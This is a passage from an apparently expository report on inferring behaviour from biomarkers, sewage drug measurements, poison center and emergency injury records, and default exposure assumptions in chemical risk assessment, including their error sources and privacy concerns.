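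For chemicals with half-lives of several years, one blood sample is a good measure of long-term intake, but it does not show whether a person took in a little every day or a lot ten years ago.

### Cotinine and people who deny smoking

The body turns nicotine into cotinine, which has a half-life of roughly 16 hours. That is short, but most smokers smoke every day, so one sample is usually enough to identify them. Researchers can then compare the result with what people say about their smoking.

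| Group | Said they smoked | Tested positive | Share of positives who denied it, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian women | 18.6% | 19.0% | 2% |
| Men in the country of Georgia | 50.5% | 55.2% | 9% |
| Female volunteer soldiers | 19.3% | 26.3% | 27% |
| South Korean women, 2008–2009 | 6.6% | 14.5% | 54% |
| Women in Georgia | 5.1% | 11.9% | 57% |

The Georgian figures are from *A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia* and the others from *Verifying the accuracy of self-reported smoking behavior in female volunteer soldiers*. The last column assumes that everyone who admitted smoking also tested positive. If some did not, more of those who tested positive must have denied smoking.

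This pattern probably arises partly because women hide smoking where few women smoke openly, but test errors would also produce it. *Respiratory health outcomes in adolescents who vape* (2026) used a cut-off that reportedly classifies 97% of active users and 94% of everyone else correctly. If 5% of women smoked and all of them admitted it, a test like that would still be positive for more than 10%, because it would wrongly flag 6% of the nonsmokers. The Canadian test must have been more accurate, or it would have flagged about 23% of the women. Researchers also commonly choose a cut-off by comparing cotinine with people's own answers, so a smoker who denies smoking can be counted as a test error.

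Self-reports and test results can give similar smoking rates overall even when they disagree for many people, in both directions. In a 2024 survey in Vietnam, 18.3% of people said they smoked and 21.0% tested positive for cotinine in their urine, according to *Urinary cotinine concentration as a biomarker of environmental exposure to Nicotine*. But 9.9% of the self-described nonsmokers tested positive and 29.4% of the self-described smokers tested negative, or about 8% and 5% of everyone surveyed. Some of the first group may have been breathing other people's smoke, and some of the second may smoke only now and then.

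Cotinine also shows exposures that people do not know about. In a Japanese study of pregnant women, *Determination of Urinary Cotinine Cut-Off Concentrations for Pregnant Women*, 27,143 participants (31.9%) had cotinine in the range for passive smoking but were unaware of any exposure, so a better questionnaire would not have found them.

Pregnant women have a strong reason to deny smoking. *Heavy smoking during pregnancy as a marker for other risk factors* cites an NHANES estimate that about 20% of pregnant American smokers do not disclose it, and a range of 13% to 25% in other studies, depending on the cotinine cut-off. *Urinary cotinine cut-off value in categorising cigarette smoking status* (Brajenović, Brčić Karačonji and colleagues, 2025) notes that pregnant women also clear cotinine faster than other people, so a cut-off meant for other adults would miss some pregnant smokers.

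People who admit to smoking can also misstate how much they smoke. *Underreporting of non-study cigarette use by study participants* reexamined a trial in which volunteers received low-nicotine cigarettes and reported any others they smoked. In one group with the lowest nicotine content, volunteers reported smoking two other cigarettes a day, but their biomarkers suggested 16.5. Across the groups, volunteers left out an estimated 82% to 91% of the other cigarettes they smoked. The estimates for individuals varied enormously, but the average gap is too large to be explained by forgetting.

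*Sociodemographic characteristics and diabetes predict invalid self-reported non-smoking* found that false denials of smoking among American adults varied with age, education, diabetes, and race and gender. An epidemiologist who adjusts for self-reported smoking will therefore remove the confounding better in some groups than in others.

### Predicting habits from blood chemistry

Cotinine comes almost entirely from nicotine, but researchers have also tried to recognize habits from substances that everyone has in their blood. In *Classifying smoking status using linear and non-linear models*, de Oliveira Souza, Filgueiras and colleagues (2026) used 23 routine measurements, such as cholesterol, potassium, blood pressure and age, to tell 94 smokers from 94 nonsmokers in northern England. They trained several models on 132 people and tested them on the other 56. The best model correctly classified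 24 of 28 smokers and 21 of 28 nonsmokers, or 80% overall.

That accuracy depends on having equal numbers of smokers and nonsmokers. Before the researchers balanced the sample, 23% of participants smoked. At that rate, only about half of the people the model flagged would be smokers. Still, a clinic that had never asked about smoking could use an ordinary checkup to guess much better than chance.

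Diet studies usually report a test's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who eats a food scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Habit | Sample | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking alcohol | Urine | 0.99 |
| Eating red meat | Blood | 0.92 |
| Eating cheese | Urine | 0.88 |
| Drinking beer | Blood | 0.71–0.80 |
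| Drinking white wine | Urine | 0.66 for several metabolites |
| Drinking almond or rice milk | Urine | 0.64 |

The urine results are from *Identification and Reproducibility of Urinary Metabolomic Biomarkers of Habitual Food Intake* and the blood results from *Identification of Single and Combined Serum Metabolites Associated with Food Intake*. Alcohol is easy to detect because the body turns it into ethyl glucuronide, which has hardly any other source, but most foods have no marker this specific.

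These numbers measure agreement with what people said they ate, and the models were trained on those same reports, which leave out cake and beer. If heavy drinkers say they drink moderately, a model that matches their answers perfectly will also be wrong about them. One solution is to control what people eat. *Identification and validation of poly-metabolite scores for diets high in ultra-processed food* used blood, urine and diet recalls from 718 older Americans to build its scores. It then tested them on 20 people who had lived in a research hospital for four weeks, spending two weeks on a diet with 80% of its energy from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet with none. The scores differed between the two diets, which is much better evidence than agreement with another set of recalls, though few people eat either diet at home.

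Medicines are easier to recognize than foods because most of them don't occur naturally in the body. *Matching Drug Metabolites from Non-Targeted Metabolomics to Self-Reported Medication* (Suhre, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) compares drug traces in the blood of Qatari volunteers with the medicines they had listed. *A resource to empirically establish drug exposure records* (2025) describes a reference library for finding drugs in samples that laboratories analyzed for some other purpose. Searching these samples can reveal medicines missing from medical records, such as those bought online or taken from a relative's leftover supply. But a drug trace doesn't always mean someone took a medicine. The antifungal natamycin treats eye infections but is also a preservative in dairy products, so a trace of it may come from cheese.

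### Hundreds of exposures at once

The exposome is everything a person is exposed to over a lifetime, and researchers who study it try to measure as much of it as they can. In 2010 Chirag Patel and colleagues tested 266 nutrients, pollutants and other factors from NHANES for links to type 2 diabetes. Even if none of them were linked to diabetes, about 13 would look significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers checked their findings in separate rounds of the survey. People with more beta-carotene in their blood were less likely to have diabetes, and people with more of one pesticide residue were more likely to have it.

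Confounding makes it hard to draw causal conclusions from such results, since people with high beta-carotene levels eat more vegetables and probably smoke less. But these correlations are useful for inferring how people live, because many weak signs of one habit can add up to a good guess, as baby wipes and bubble bath did in the shopping records.

### The sewage of a city

A treatment plant collects the urine of everyone connected to it. To estimate how much of a drug a community takes, chemists combine a full day's sewage into one sample and calculate:

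consumption = concentration × flow ÷ population × (mass ratio ÷ fraction excreted)

The mass ratio is the molecular weight of the drug divided by that of its metabolite, which for cocaine is benzoylecgonine. Suppose that sewage contains 500 nanograms of benzoylecgonine per liter and the flow is 200 liters per person per day. That is 0.1 milligrams per person per day, or 100 milligrams per 1,000 people. Rapp‐Wright, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *High temporal resolution monitoring of illicit drug consumption across England*, multiply by 3.59 to convert benzoylecgonine to cocaine. In this example, that gives 359 milligrams of pure cocaine per 1,000 people per day.

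The factor has changed. *Cocaine in surface waters*, which introduced the method for cocaine in 2005, used 2.33, because studies suggested that about 45% of a dose leaves the body as benzoylecgonine (303 ÷ 289 ÷ 0.45). A factor of 3.59 implies about 29%. The same sewage would have given an estimate of 233 milligrams of cocaine then and gives 359 now, which is 54% more with no change in anyone's behavior. Comparisons between cities or years are safer, since the factor cancels out if it is the same for each.

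For this reason, the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) publishes the measured residues without converting them. EUDA's *Wastewater analysis and drugs* (2026) covers 115 cities in 25 countries, with most cities sampled for one week in the spring of 2025. In cities with data for both 2024 and 2025, residues of cocaine rose by 22% and of ketamine by 41%, while residues of MDMA (ecstasy) fell by almost 16%. Residues of cannabis, amphetamine and methamphetamine changed little overall.

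Cocaine residues were highest in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, and low in most cities in the east. Amphetamine was most common in the north and center of Europe. Methamphetamine, once largely confined to Czechia and Slovakia, is now also found in Germany, Spain and Türkiye. In about half of the countries with several sites, the largest city had more cocaine residue per person than the smaller ones. According to the EUDA, universities, nightlife and the age of the population may explain part of the difference between cities within a country.

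More than three-quarters of the cities had more cocaine and MDMA in their sewage from Friday to Monday than from Tuesday to Thursday. About half had more ketamine from Friday to Monday. Cannabis and amphetamine were spread more evenly over the week, which suggests that more of their users take them daily.

With more frequent samples, researchers can detect the effects of single events. Rapp-Wright and colleagues analyzed 1,746 samples from 15 English treatment plants in 2022. Cocaine consumption was about 21% higher on the Fridays and Mondays of holiday weekends than on ordinary Fridays and Mondays. They also found unusually high values around Halloween and England's World Cup matches, but some of these fell on weekends, when consumption is higher anyway.

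### Errors in the sewage estimates

Every term in the formula is uncertain, and so are some facts that it leaves out.

**Population.** A plant's official population does not include commuters and tourists. If 20,000 visitors come to a city of 100,000 and behave like the residents, consumption per head will look 20% too high. *Pharmaceutical and Recreational Drug Usage Patterns during and Post COVID-19* avoids counting people by measuring 5-HIAA, a natural breakdown product that the average person excretes at 4.16 milligrams a day. If a sample has 500 nanograms of benzoylecgonine for every 20,800 nanograms of 5-HIAA, then 4.16 milligrams of 5-HIAA corresponds to 0.1 milligrams of benzoylecgonine per person per day, as in the example above. This calculation doesn't require the sewage flow either. Other researchers have used mobile phone data to count the people present.

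People who smoke crack cocaine excrete a different share of the drug as benzoylecgonine than people who snort powder. The statistical model in *Illicit and pharmaceutical drug consumption estimated via wastewater analysis. Part B* therefore includes the proportion of cocaine that people smoke. That proportion describes behavior and has to come from a survey or from drug services.

Cocaine that enters the sewer unchanged can turn into benzoylecgonine, the metabolite used to estimate cocaine use, before it reaches the treatment plant. *Evaluation of Illicit Drug Consumption by Wastewater Analysis* points out that estimates will be too high if researchers ignore this. Heroin's specific metabolite breaks down in sewage, and Rapp-Wright and colleagues multiply what is left by 86.9, so a tiny measurement error becomes a large error in the estimate. Morphine, which the body also makes from heroin,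 is more stable, but hospitals use it too.

Someone who flushes a bag of cocaine down the toilet adds to the total measured in sewage without taking any. Chemists can often notice this because the ratio of cocaine to benzoylecgonine rises well above the usual 0.02 to 0.2.

### Surveys and seizures

Sewage measurements show the total amount of a drug used but not the number of users. At 50 milligrams a dose, 359 milligrams is about seven doses, which could mean seven people took one each or one person took them all. Surveys can distinguish these cases, but only if users answer honestly. Using both sources limits errors better than using either alone.

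McCulloch, Bergen-Cico and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of self-reported survey and wastewater-based epidemiology measures of cocaine use*, compared the two methods at an American university. In the survey, 0.13% of students living on campus were regular users, and sewage from four dormitory sites gave 0.12%. The match is weak evidence because 0.13% was one student out of 762, and the true figure could easily be anything up to about 0.7%. The researchers took the sewage flow from national averages instead of measuring it. They also seem to have divided doses per 1,000 residents by the number of residents in each dormitory, which makes their figures for single dormitories unreliable, though correcting this leaves the overall figure the same. About 3% of the students said they had used cocaine at some point that semester, and a few days of sewage samples would miss most of them.

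McCulloch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found self-reports generally agreed well with wastewater data, and agreed better when people knew that an honest answer would have no consequences.

Seizures are a poorer measure of consumption, because they depend on how hard the police look as well as on supply. But sewage data can show how a seizure affects consumption. On March 17, 2022, British authorities seized 3.7 tonnes of cocaine at Southampton, roughly what the 11.8 million people served by the 15 English plants would use in 113 days at the average rate. Consumption fell by 14% to 74% from February to March at all eight sites with data for both months, and had recovered at most of them by April. But the seizure came more than halfway through March, so it may not explain the whole drop.

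The English estimates can also change quickly. According to the Home Office's *Wastewater analysis* (2026), estimated cocaine consumption at 16 English sites rose by 17% between 2021 and 2026 but fell by 7% in the final year. Estimated ketamine consumption fell by 11% between early 2025 and early 2026, after years of growth. The Home Office has since reduced the program to those 16 sites and no longer estimates MDMA consumption.

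### Prisons, schools and single buildings

Nobody asks a city's residents for permission to sample their sewage, and most people would probably not mind. One person's dose disappears in the sewage of a city. A 50-milligram dose of cocaine produces about 14 milligrams of benzoylecgonine, and what happens next depends on how many people share the sewer (at 200 liters each):

| People on the sewer | Benzoylecgonine from one dose |
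|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 ng/L |
| 1,000 | 70 ng/L |
| 100 | 700 ng/L |
| 4 | 17,400 ng/L |

The laboratory that McCulloch and colleagues used could measure concentrations down to 1.2 nanograms per liter. It would easily detect a single dose in sewage from 100 people. Testing sewage from four people is practically a drug test of their household, done without their consent.

Researchers have sampled sewage from schools, prisons, workplaces, music festivals and particular neighborhoods. EUDA warns that this can identify a particular group within a community. The danger is greatest where one authority runs the building and can punish the people in it. A prison governor who learns that one wing's sewage contains a lot of drugs could search every cell or cancel visits, and prisoners who took nothing would suffer too. Prisoners also can't avoid the sampling by using a different toilet. McCulloch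 and colleagues raise a milder concern about dormitories, that careless handling of the data could stigmatize a residence.

SCORE, the European network behind the city study, published ethical guidelines in 2016 that describe the main risks of this research and ways to reduce them. One precaution is to hide the location. Rapp-Wright and colleagues label their plants with letters because of confidentiality agreements, and *Understanding Consumption of Illicit Drugs and New Psychoactive Substances in Australia* (2026) reports flow per person because total flow could show which town a plant serves. Hiding the location from readers does not help if the body that commissioned the samples could itself do harm.

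### What researchers can learn without asking anyone

Smoking, drinking, drug use and many medicines leave traces that a laboratory can detect without interviewing anyone. Some foods do too, but less reliably. Putting objects in the mouth, spending time outdoors and handling a machine in a particular way leave no chemical trace specific to them, so a high pesticide level in a toddler's urine could result from many different behaviors.

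Sewage can show the rate of a behavior in a community and how it varies by place and day of the week, but not how one person's behavior changes over time. A series of blood or urine samples can show that someone stopped smoking in March, and a strand of hair, which grows about a centimeter a month, can preserve a rough history of drug use. None of these methods shows why people behaved as they did.

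The methods also depend on earlier self-reports. Researchers learned which metabolites go with red meat by asking people what they ate, and they chose many cotinine cut-offs by asking people whether they smoked. They can then apply the results to people who were never asked. An AI with the published factors and a set of blood tests could do the same.

An AI that had both the test results and people's own answers could also see which groups misreport smoking, as it could with dieters and food. Misreported smoking is easier to interpret because people rarely forget that they smoke, though they may forget a snack. If the tests were accurate enough, the AI could work out who conceals smoking without first understanding shame.

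## Poison center and injury records

A urine test can show that a toddler swallowed medicine, but not that his grandmother had left the bottle open beside her bed. People usually reveal details like that when something goes wrong and they have to explain it to a nurse. In the United States, the National Poison Data System stores these explanations from calls to poison centers, and the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) stores them from visits to hospital emergency departments.

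### How a phone call becomes a record

The United States has more than 50 poison centers, which anyone can call for free at any hour. The specialists who answer are mostly nurses and pharmacists, and they enter each case in a database as they handle it (Mowry, Spyker and colleagues, 2015, *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers' National Poison Data System*). They choose the product from a list of over 400,000 and record details such as the patient's age, symptoms and treatment. In nearly half of the cases, they call back to find out what happened. Each center's computer sends its new cases to the national system about every eight minutes.

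The specialists also choose a code for the reason:

| Reason | Meaning | Share of cases, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional, general | Accidents with no code of their own, including most of those involving small children | 54.2% |
| Therapeutic error | The wrong medicine, dose or patient | 12.5% |
| Unintentional misuse | Using a household product wrongly by mistake | 5.6% |
| Intentional misuse | Using something wrongly on purpose, but not to get high | 2.5% |
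| Abuse | Using something to get high | 2.2% |
| Suspected self-harm | | 10.5% |
| Everything else | Bites, work accidents, side effects, unknown reasons | 12.5% |

Two people can use the same product in the same wrong way, and one case may be coded as intentional misuse and the other as abuse, depending on what each person wanted from it. Over half of all cases get a code that means little more than that the exposure was accidental. The system has 54 further codes for the circumstances, such as a mix-up between two medicines, but specialists used them in only 18.6% of cases.

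The Oregon Poison Center (2025) reported similar shares for 2024, with 13% for suspected self-harm, 3% for misuse and 2% for abuse. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar lines.)

Poison centers across the country handled 2,092,689 human exposures in 2024, about six for every 1,000 people, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. Of these exposures, 83% caused at most a minor effect.

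| Age | Unintentional | Intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| 6 to 12 | 83.4% | 12.6% |
| 13 to 19 | 35.6% | 60.2% |
| 20 and over | 64.1% | 28.6% |
| All ages | 77.8% | 17.7% |

"Intentional" covers misuse and abuse as well as suspected self-harm.

### How an emergency visit becomes a record

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has run the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) since the 1970s. It draws a random sample of 100 hospitals after sorting them by size and location, with a separate group for children's hospitals. *Modernization or Misstep?* (Griffin, 2026) describes how a coordinator reads the day's emergency records, picks out the injuries that involve a consumer product, codes the patient's age, the product and other details, and adds a short narrative. The product codes are specific enough to separate riding mowers from walk-behind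 mowers.

An invented narrative might read: "2-year-old boy climbed on counter while mother was on phone, ate vitamins from open bottle." The codes would record his age and sex, the product and the diagnosis, but only the narrative would include the counter, the phone and the open bottle. Hospital coders learn to copy what doctors and nurses wrote without interpreting it, so if nobody asked where the bottle was, the narrative won't include that detail.

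To get a national figure, CPSC gives each case a weight, roughly the number of cases it stands for across the country, and adds up the weights. In 2024, only 77 of the 100 hospitals reported. They recorded 1,729 drug poisonings of children under five, from which CPSC estimated 48,099 nationally, or about 28 for each recorded case. The standard error is 11% of the estimate, so the true figure probably lies between 38,000 and 58,000.

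Emergency visits for product injuries rose 18.2% in 2024, to roughly 15 million, after rising only 0.6% the year before, according to the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*. Americans' habits probably didn't change that much in a year. CPSC has been adding and replacing hospitals in its sample since 2019, which may explain some of the jump.

From July 2000, some of the hospitals also recorded injuries unrelated to products, in a joint program with CDC called the All Injury Program. It collected about 500,000 cases a year and sorted them by intent, such as accident, assault or self-harm. According to CDC's *About Nonfatal Injury Data*, the hospital coder chose the intent, and a second coder at CPSC headquarters read the narrative to confirm it.

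### Cuts and a redesign

The All Injury Program closed in the spring of 2025. CDC's injury center lost about 200 employees that April, according to *Accidental death data threatened by Trump CDC cuts* (Axios, 2025), and hospitals learned by email on April 11 that the program was ending. A source told Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, that NEISS would collect 20% to 65% less data as a result.

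CPSC is now rebuilding what remains. In July 2026, it announced a remodeled system, NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully in effect by the beginning of 2027 (CPSC, 2026). Software will scan patients' electronic records automatically. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System*, reports that the system will grow from about 400,000 records a year to 2 million and will include hospitals in all 50 states instead of 36.

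The plan has met with opposition. Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026), in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*, reported that CPSC was pressing hospitals to hand over emergency patients' records, including records of injuries that involve no product. In September, 12 Democratic lawmakers asked the agency to suspend the project. They noted in their letter (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2026) that the existing manual tells hospitals not to send names, birthdates or addresses, and that fewer than 1% of cases lead to a follow-up investigation. In November, four lawmakers again asked for a pause. CPSC maintains that NEISS-R will strengthen privacy.

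The poison data seem to have had no comparable break. The centers' own association, America's Poison Centers, publishes them, and according to its *Annual Reports*, the report for 2024 appeared in *Clinical Toxicology* in 2025, on the usual schedule.

### Toddlers, dosing errors and the news

In 2013, poison centers recorded 8,294 exposures for every 100,000 one-year-olds, or about one for every 12 children. For ages three to five, the rate was about 2,200, almost three-quarters lower. Yet in EPA's figures, children aged three to five mouth objects indoors only about 30% less often than one-year-olds. The older children have probably learned that some things aren't food, or can follow a warning. An assessor who predicted these exposures from mouthing rates alone would greatly overestimate them at ages three to five.

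Dosing errors also change with age. Mowry and colleagues counted 289,699 of them in 2013, including these:

| What happened | Cases | Patient aged 5 or under | Patient aged 20 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took or gave a dose twice | 81,591 | 17% | 58% |
| Wrong medicine | 46,802 | 16% | 59% |
| Someone else's medicine | 23,247 | 17% | 51% |
| Confused units of measure | 10,391 | 58% | 18% |
| Dispensing cup error | 5,892 | 66% | 11% |
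| Dose ten times too large or small | 1,282 | 57% | 27% |

An adult who takes a tablet twice has usually forgotten the first one, and a pill box with a compartment for each day would help. A parent who mistakes milliliters for teaspoons needs a clearer label or an oral syringe. People who take the wrong medicine may have confused two containers that look alike. A similar accident happens when someone pours cleaning fluid into a soda bottle and another person mistakes it for a drink.

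Calls to poison centers also change with events in the news. In the first three months of 2020, CDC counted 45,550 calls about cleaners and disinfectants, 20% more than a year earlier, as people tried to protect their homes from the coronavirus. In July 2021, calls about ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people took for COVID-19, reached about five times their usual level.

Poison center records also reflect trends in what people consume. America's Poison Centers (2026) counted 1,195 exposures to chocolates, gummies and similar products containing psychedelic mushrooms between January 2023 and June 2025. In 68.5% of them, people had taken the product on purpose. The rest may have thought it was ordinary candy.

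Sometimes fear accounts for most of the calls. On May 2, 2006, poison centers recorded 602 children at one Midwestern school who had noticed a bad smell and become anxious, with no lasting effects. Air measurements would probably not have predicted that many cases.

### Child-resistant packaging

Since the 1970s, federal rules have required child-resistant packaging for most prescription drugs taken by mouth and for many other hazardous products. Manufacturers test a package on children aged 42 to 51 months, who get five minutes to open it, then watch an adult open it, then get another five minutes. A package can pass even if one child in five opens it, because the rules require only that at least 85% of the children fail in the first five minutes and at least 80% fail over the whole test. At least 90% of a group of older adults must also be able to open it.

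In 1996 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at CPSC, estimated how the rules had affected deaths from oral prescription drugs among children under five. He compared actual deaths with the number he would have expected without the packaging, after allowing for changes in drug use and in child safety generally. The death rate was about 1.4 per million children lower than projected, a reduction of up to 45%, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 through 1992. Because the estimate uses deaths, it is not affected by who decides to call a poison center, but it relies on a projection of how many children would have died without the caps, which nobody can observe.

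Another economist, Kip Viscusi, had argued in 1984 that the caps had a "lulling effect". Parents might leave bottles within reach because they trusted the caps, or leave the caps off because they found them a nuisance. He found no clear benefit for aspirin beyond the existing downward trend. The test with children could not have detected a lulling effect, since it measures what children can open, not what parents do at home. Rodgers' estimate suggests that the caps did much more good than harm overall, at least for prescription drugs.

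### Who calls and what they admit

Calling a poison center is voluntary, and the callers are often worried parents. According to the National Safety Council, children aged five or under account for 40% of the exposures that poison centers record, but people aged 19 and over account for 91% of nonfatal poisonings in emergency departments and 99% of poisoning deaths. Poison center calls alone would therefore make poisoning look like mainly a problem of young children.

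Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The centers recorded 9.3 exposures per 1,000 people in 1996 and 6.1 in 2024. People may be having fewer accidents, or they may be looking up advice online instead of calling. Online searching must explain part of the drop, because calls made only for information fell by 65% between 2013 and 2024. The centers' figures also leave out cases that people enter in webPOISONCONTROL, an online tool that gives advice without a call.

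Callers may also hide what happened. A parent who left a bottle open has a reason to say that the child climbed for it, much as people in the diet surveys had reasons to leave out cake. Someone who has harmed themselves may call it an accident because they are ashamed or afraid of the consequences. The specialist can record a suspicion, but two specialists may judge the same story differently.

Hospital coders can get intent wrong even when the notes are fairly clear. In a 2022 study of gunshot injuries at three American hospitals, researchers read the full records and found that the hospitals had coded about 28% of the assaults as accidents. One likely cause is a national rule that hospitals code an injury as an accident when the notes do not give the intent. NEISS uses its own coders, so its error rate may be different.

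In 2013, a panel of four specialists in childhood poisoning read the poison centers' own files on patients under 20 who had died, and found a similar weakness. The reason code often missed the complexities of the case, and many narratives were unclear about what had led up to the poisoning, so the panel wrote guidelines for better narratives.

### Machines that read narratives

Reading hundreds of thousands of narratives takes a lot of staff, so researchers have trained software to do some of it. In 2015 Helen Marucci-Wellman and colleagues used two simple programs to sort 15,000 short accounts of work injuries from insurance claims by type of event. Such programs learn which words go with which category, for example that an account containing "ladder" and "slipped" probably describes a fall. A person coded the 32% of accounts on which the programs disagreed or neither was confident. Together,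 the programs and human coders were 87% accurate. A few years later, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ran a public contest to code work injuries from NEISS narratives, and the winning program was almost 90% accurate.

In both cases, accuracy means agreement with human coders, so the software counts as accurate even when it repeats their mistakes. As with the cotinine tests, false alarms can outnumber real cases when a hazard is rare. If one record in 1,000 involves a particular hazard, a program that wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise nearly 20,000 false alarms in 2 million records, and someone would have to read the flagged narratives to find the 2,000 real cases.

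Griffin quotes CPSC's acting chairman as saying that the agency is investing in "AI-enabled workflows" for NEISS, but the agency has published few details. If a language model ends up writing the narratives, it may fill gaps in a doctor's notes with guesses about how such accidents happen, which the rule against interpretation is meant to prevent. The coders of the time-activity diaries did the same thing when they turned an unexplained "parking lot" into walking.

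### Wishes and mistaken beliefs

Poison centers assign a reason to every exposure, while most of the other sources leave reasons out or ask about them once, as UK Biobank does with former smokers. The codes are crude, but to learn to choose between "misuse" and "abuse", a program would have to work out from a few lines what a stranger wanted. The narratives can also include what the person believed. If a nurse writes that a man "thought it was apple juice", the record contains a false belief and the action that followed from it, and a reader needs both to understand the accident.

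Poison center and injury records give an incomplete picture of the human mind. Each narrative covers a few minutes of one person's life, and most of the people in these records made an unintended mistake. An AI would learn a great deal from them about inattention, haste and confusion at home, but rather little about what people hope for or how they argue.

Designers of bottles, labels and toys can use these records to learn how people get past safeguards. Because the narratives describe how people come to harm, they could also help someone who wants to cause it. Anyone can download the NEISS narratives. When the federal cuts began, volunteers also put a copy of the files for 2005 to 2024 in the public archive DataLumos, under the title *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) Archived Annual Data*.

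If a developer gave an AI the counts but withheld the narratives, the AI could tell a designer that dispensing cups lead to dosing errors, mostly with small children. It would have no record that some parents fill the cup because they think a full cup is one dose.

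## Replacing behavioral data with cautious default assumptions

Someone designing a medicine bottle could skip the poison center narratives and assume that every child will open the bottle and swallow everything in it. Similarly, exposure assessors who lack data use a default scenario, which is a fixed, deliberately cautious assumption about behavior. They don't need to find out what people really do if the estimated dose is acceptable even under that assumption. If this always worked, an engineer or an AI could protect people from chemicals without learning how they live.

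### The reasonable maximum exposure

EPA relies on defaults in Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up the most polluted sites in the United States. Assessors there estimate the "reasonable maximum exposure", the highest exposure they can reasonably expect at a site. EPA's *Human Health Evaluation Manual, Supplemental Guidance* (2014) gives the values for residents:

| Factor | Before 2014 | Since 2014 | What the current number is |
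|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, adult | 2 L/day | 2.5 L/day | 90th percentile of people who drink it |
| Drinking water, child under 6 | 1 L/day | 0.78 L/day | 90th percentile of children who drink it |
| Soil and dust swallowed, child | 200 mg/day | 200 mg/day | "Upper-bound" value |
| Body weight, adult | 70 kg | 80 kg | Average |
| Years in the same home | 30 | 26 | 90th percentile |
| Days a year at home | 350 | 350 | Carried over from 1991 |
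| Fish eaten | 54 g/day | None | Assessors should use local data |

Suppose a well contains 1 microgram of a carcinogen per liter. A 15-kilogram child who drinks 0.78 liters a day on 350 days a year for six years takes in 109 liters per kilogram of body weight. Another 20 years as an adult add 219. Averaged over the 25,550 days of a 70-year life, the dose is 12.8 nanograms of the carcinogen per kilogram per day. The older default values give 14.9. The estimate fell by 14% with no change in the water, mainly because the newer defaults assume a heavier adult who moves away sooner. A person who lives in the house for all 70 years would get about 2.5 times the default dose.

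The default of 350 days a year at home comes from EPA's *Standard Default Exposure Factors* (1991), which assumes people spend the other 15 days away. The Exposure Factors Handbook has no recommended value to replace it. Other Superfund values differ from the handbook's on purpose because they have to protect people with the reasonable maximum exposure, as EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

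### Pesticides and European chemicals

EPA's pesticide office has its own defaults for homes and gardens. Its *Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) for Residential Exposure Assessments* (1997) assumes that someone who treats a whole lawn covers 20,000 square feet, nearly half an acre, and that someone who treats only spots uses five gallons, enough to fill two handheld sprayers. EPA labels the lawn area "mean to upper percentile" and the five gallons "upper percentile", but it uses an average adult body weight, 71.8 kilograms. EPA revised the procedures in 2012 and, according to its *Standard Operating Procedures for Residential Pesticide Exposure Assessment*, uses the newer version for new pesticides and for its periodic review of those already on sale.

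The European Union's REACH law requires companies to register the chemicals they sell and to show that hazardous ones sold in larger quantities are safe to use. Many companies start with ECETOC TRA, a program from a research body funded by the chemical industry. To estimate workplace exposure, the company picks a type of process and enters how easily the chemical evaporates, and the program returns a concentration in the air. The company may multiply the result by 0.1 if the task takes less than 15 minutes, or by 0.6 if it takes one to four hours. Without information on duration, the company uses the estimate for a full shift.

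For consumer products, the European Chemicals Agency's simplest method assumes that all of a substance evaporates at once into a closed room of 20 cubic meters. If someone uses 50 grams of furniture polish that is 2% solvent, 1,000 milligrams enter the air and the estimated concentration is 50 milligrams per cubic meter. ConsExpo, a program from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, accounts for room size and ventilation. The Nordic report *Existing Default Values and Recommendations for Exposure Assessment* (2012) collected the defaults from these and other sources and recommended common values.

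American regulators also have to make assumptions about chemicals that are not yet sold. EPA has published a list of the defaults it uses for them, according to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists. These defaults include how much of a chemical stays in equipment before workers clean it.

### How caution compounds

The assessor in the first section multiplied the 95th percentiles of three independent factors and got an estimate that only about one person in 450 exceeds. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* covers the general case. The calculation is short for lognormal factors because taking logarithms turns their product into a sum.

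Suppose there are *n* independent factors, and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of σ. The 95th percentile of one factor lies 1.645σ above its median on this scale, so multiplying *n* of them puts the estimate *n* × 1.645σ above the median dose. But the logarithm of the dose has a standard deviation of only √n × σ, because high values of one factor often meet low values of another. The true 95th percentile therefore lies only √n × 1.645σ above the median. The estimate is too high by this factor:

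overestimate = e^(1.645 × σ × (n − √n))

With a geometric standard deviation of 2.5, someone one standard deviation above the median has 2.5 times the median value, and σ is ln 2.5, or 0.916. For three factors, the exponent is 1.645 × 0.916 × 1.268 = 1.91, and the estimate is 6.8 times the true 95th percentile.

| Factors at the 95th percentile | Percentile of the result | People above it | Overestimate, spread of 1.5 | Overestimate, spread of 2.5 |
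|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | None | None |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 450 | 2.3 times | 6.8 times |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 3.8 times | 20 times |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 6.3 times | 64 times |

As with the keen anglers at the lake, habits that go together make the estimate less excessive.

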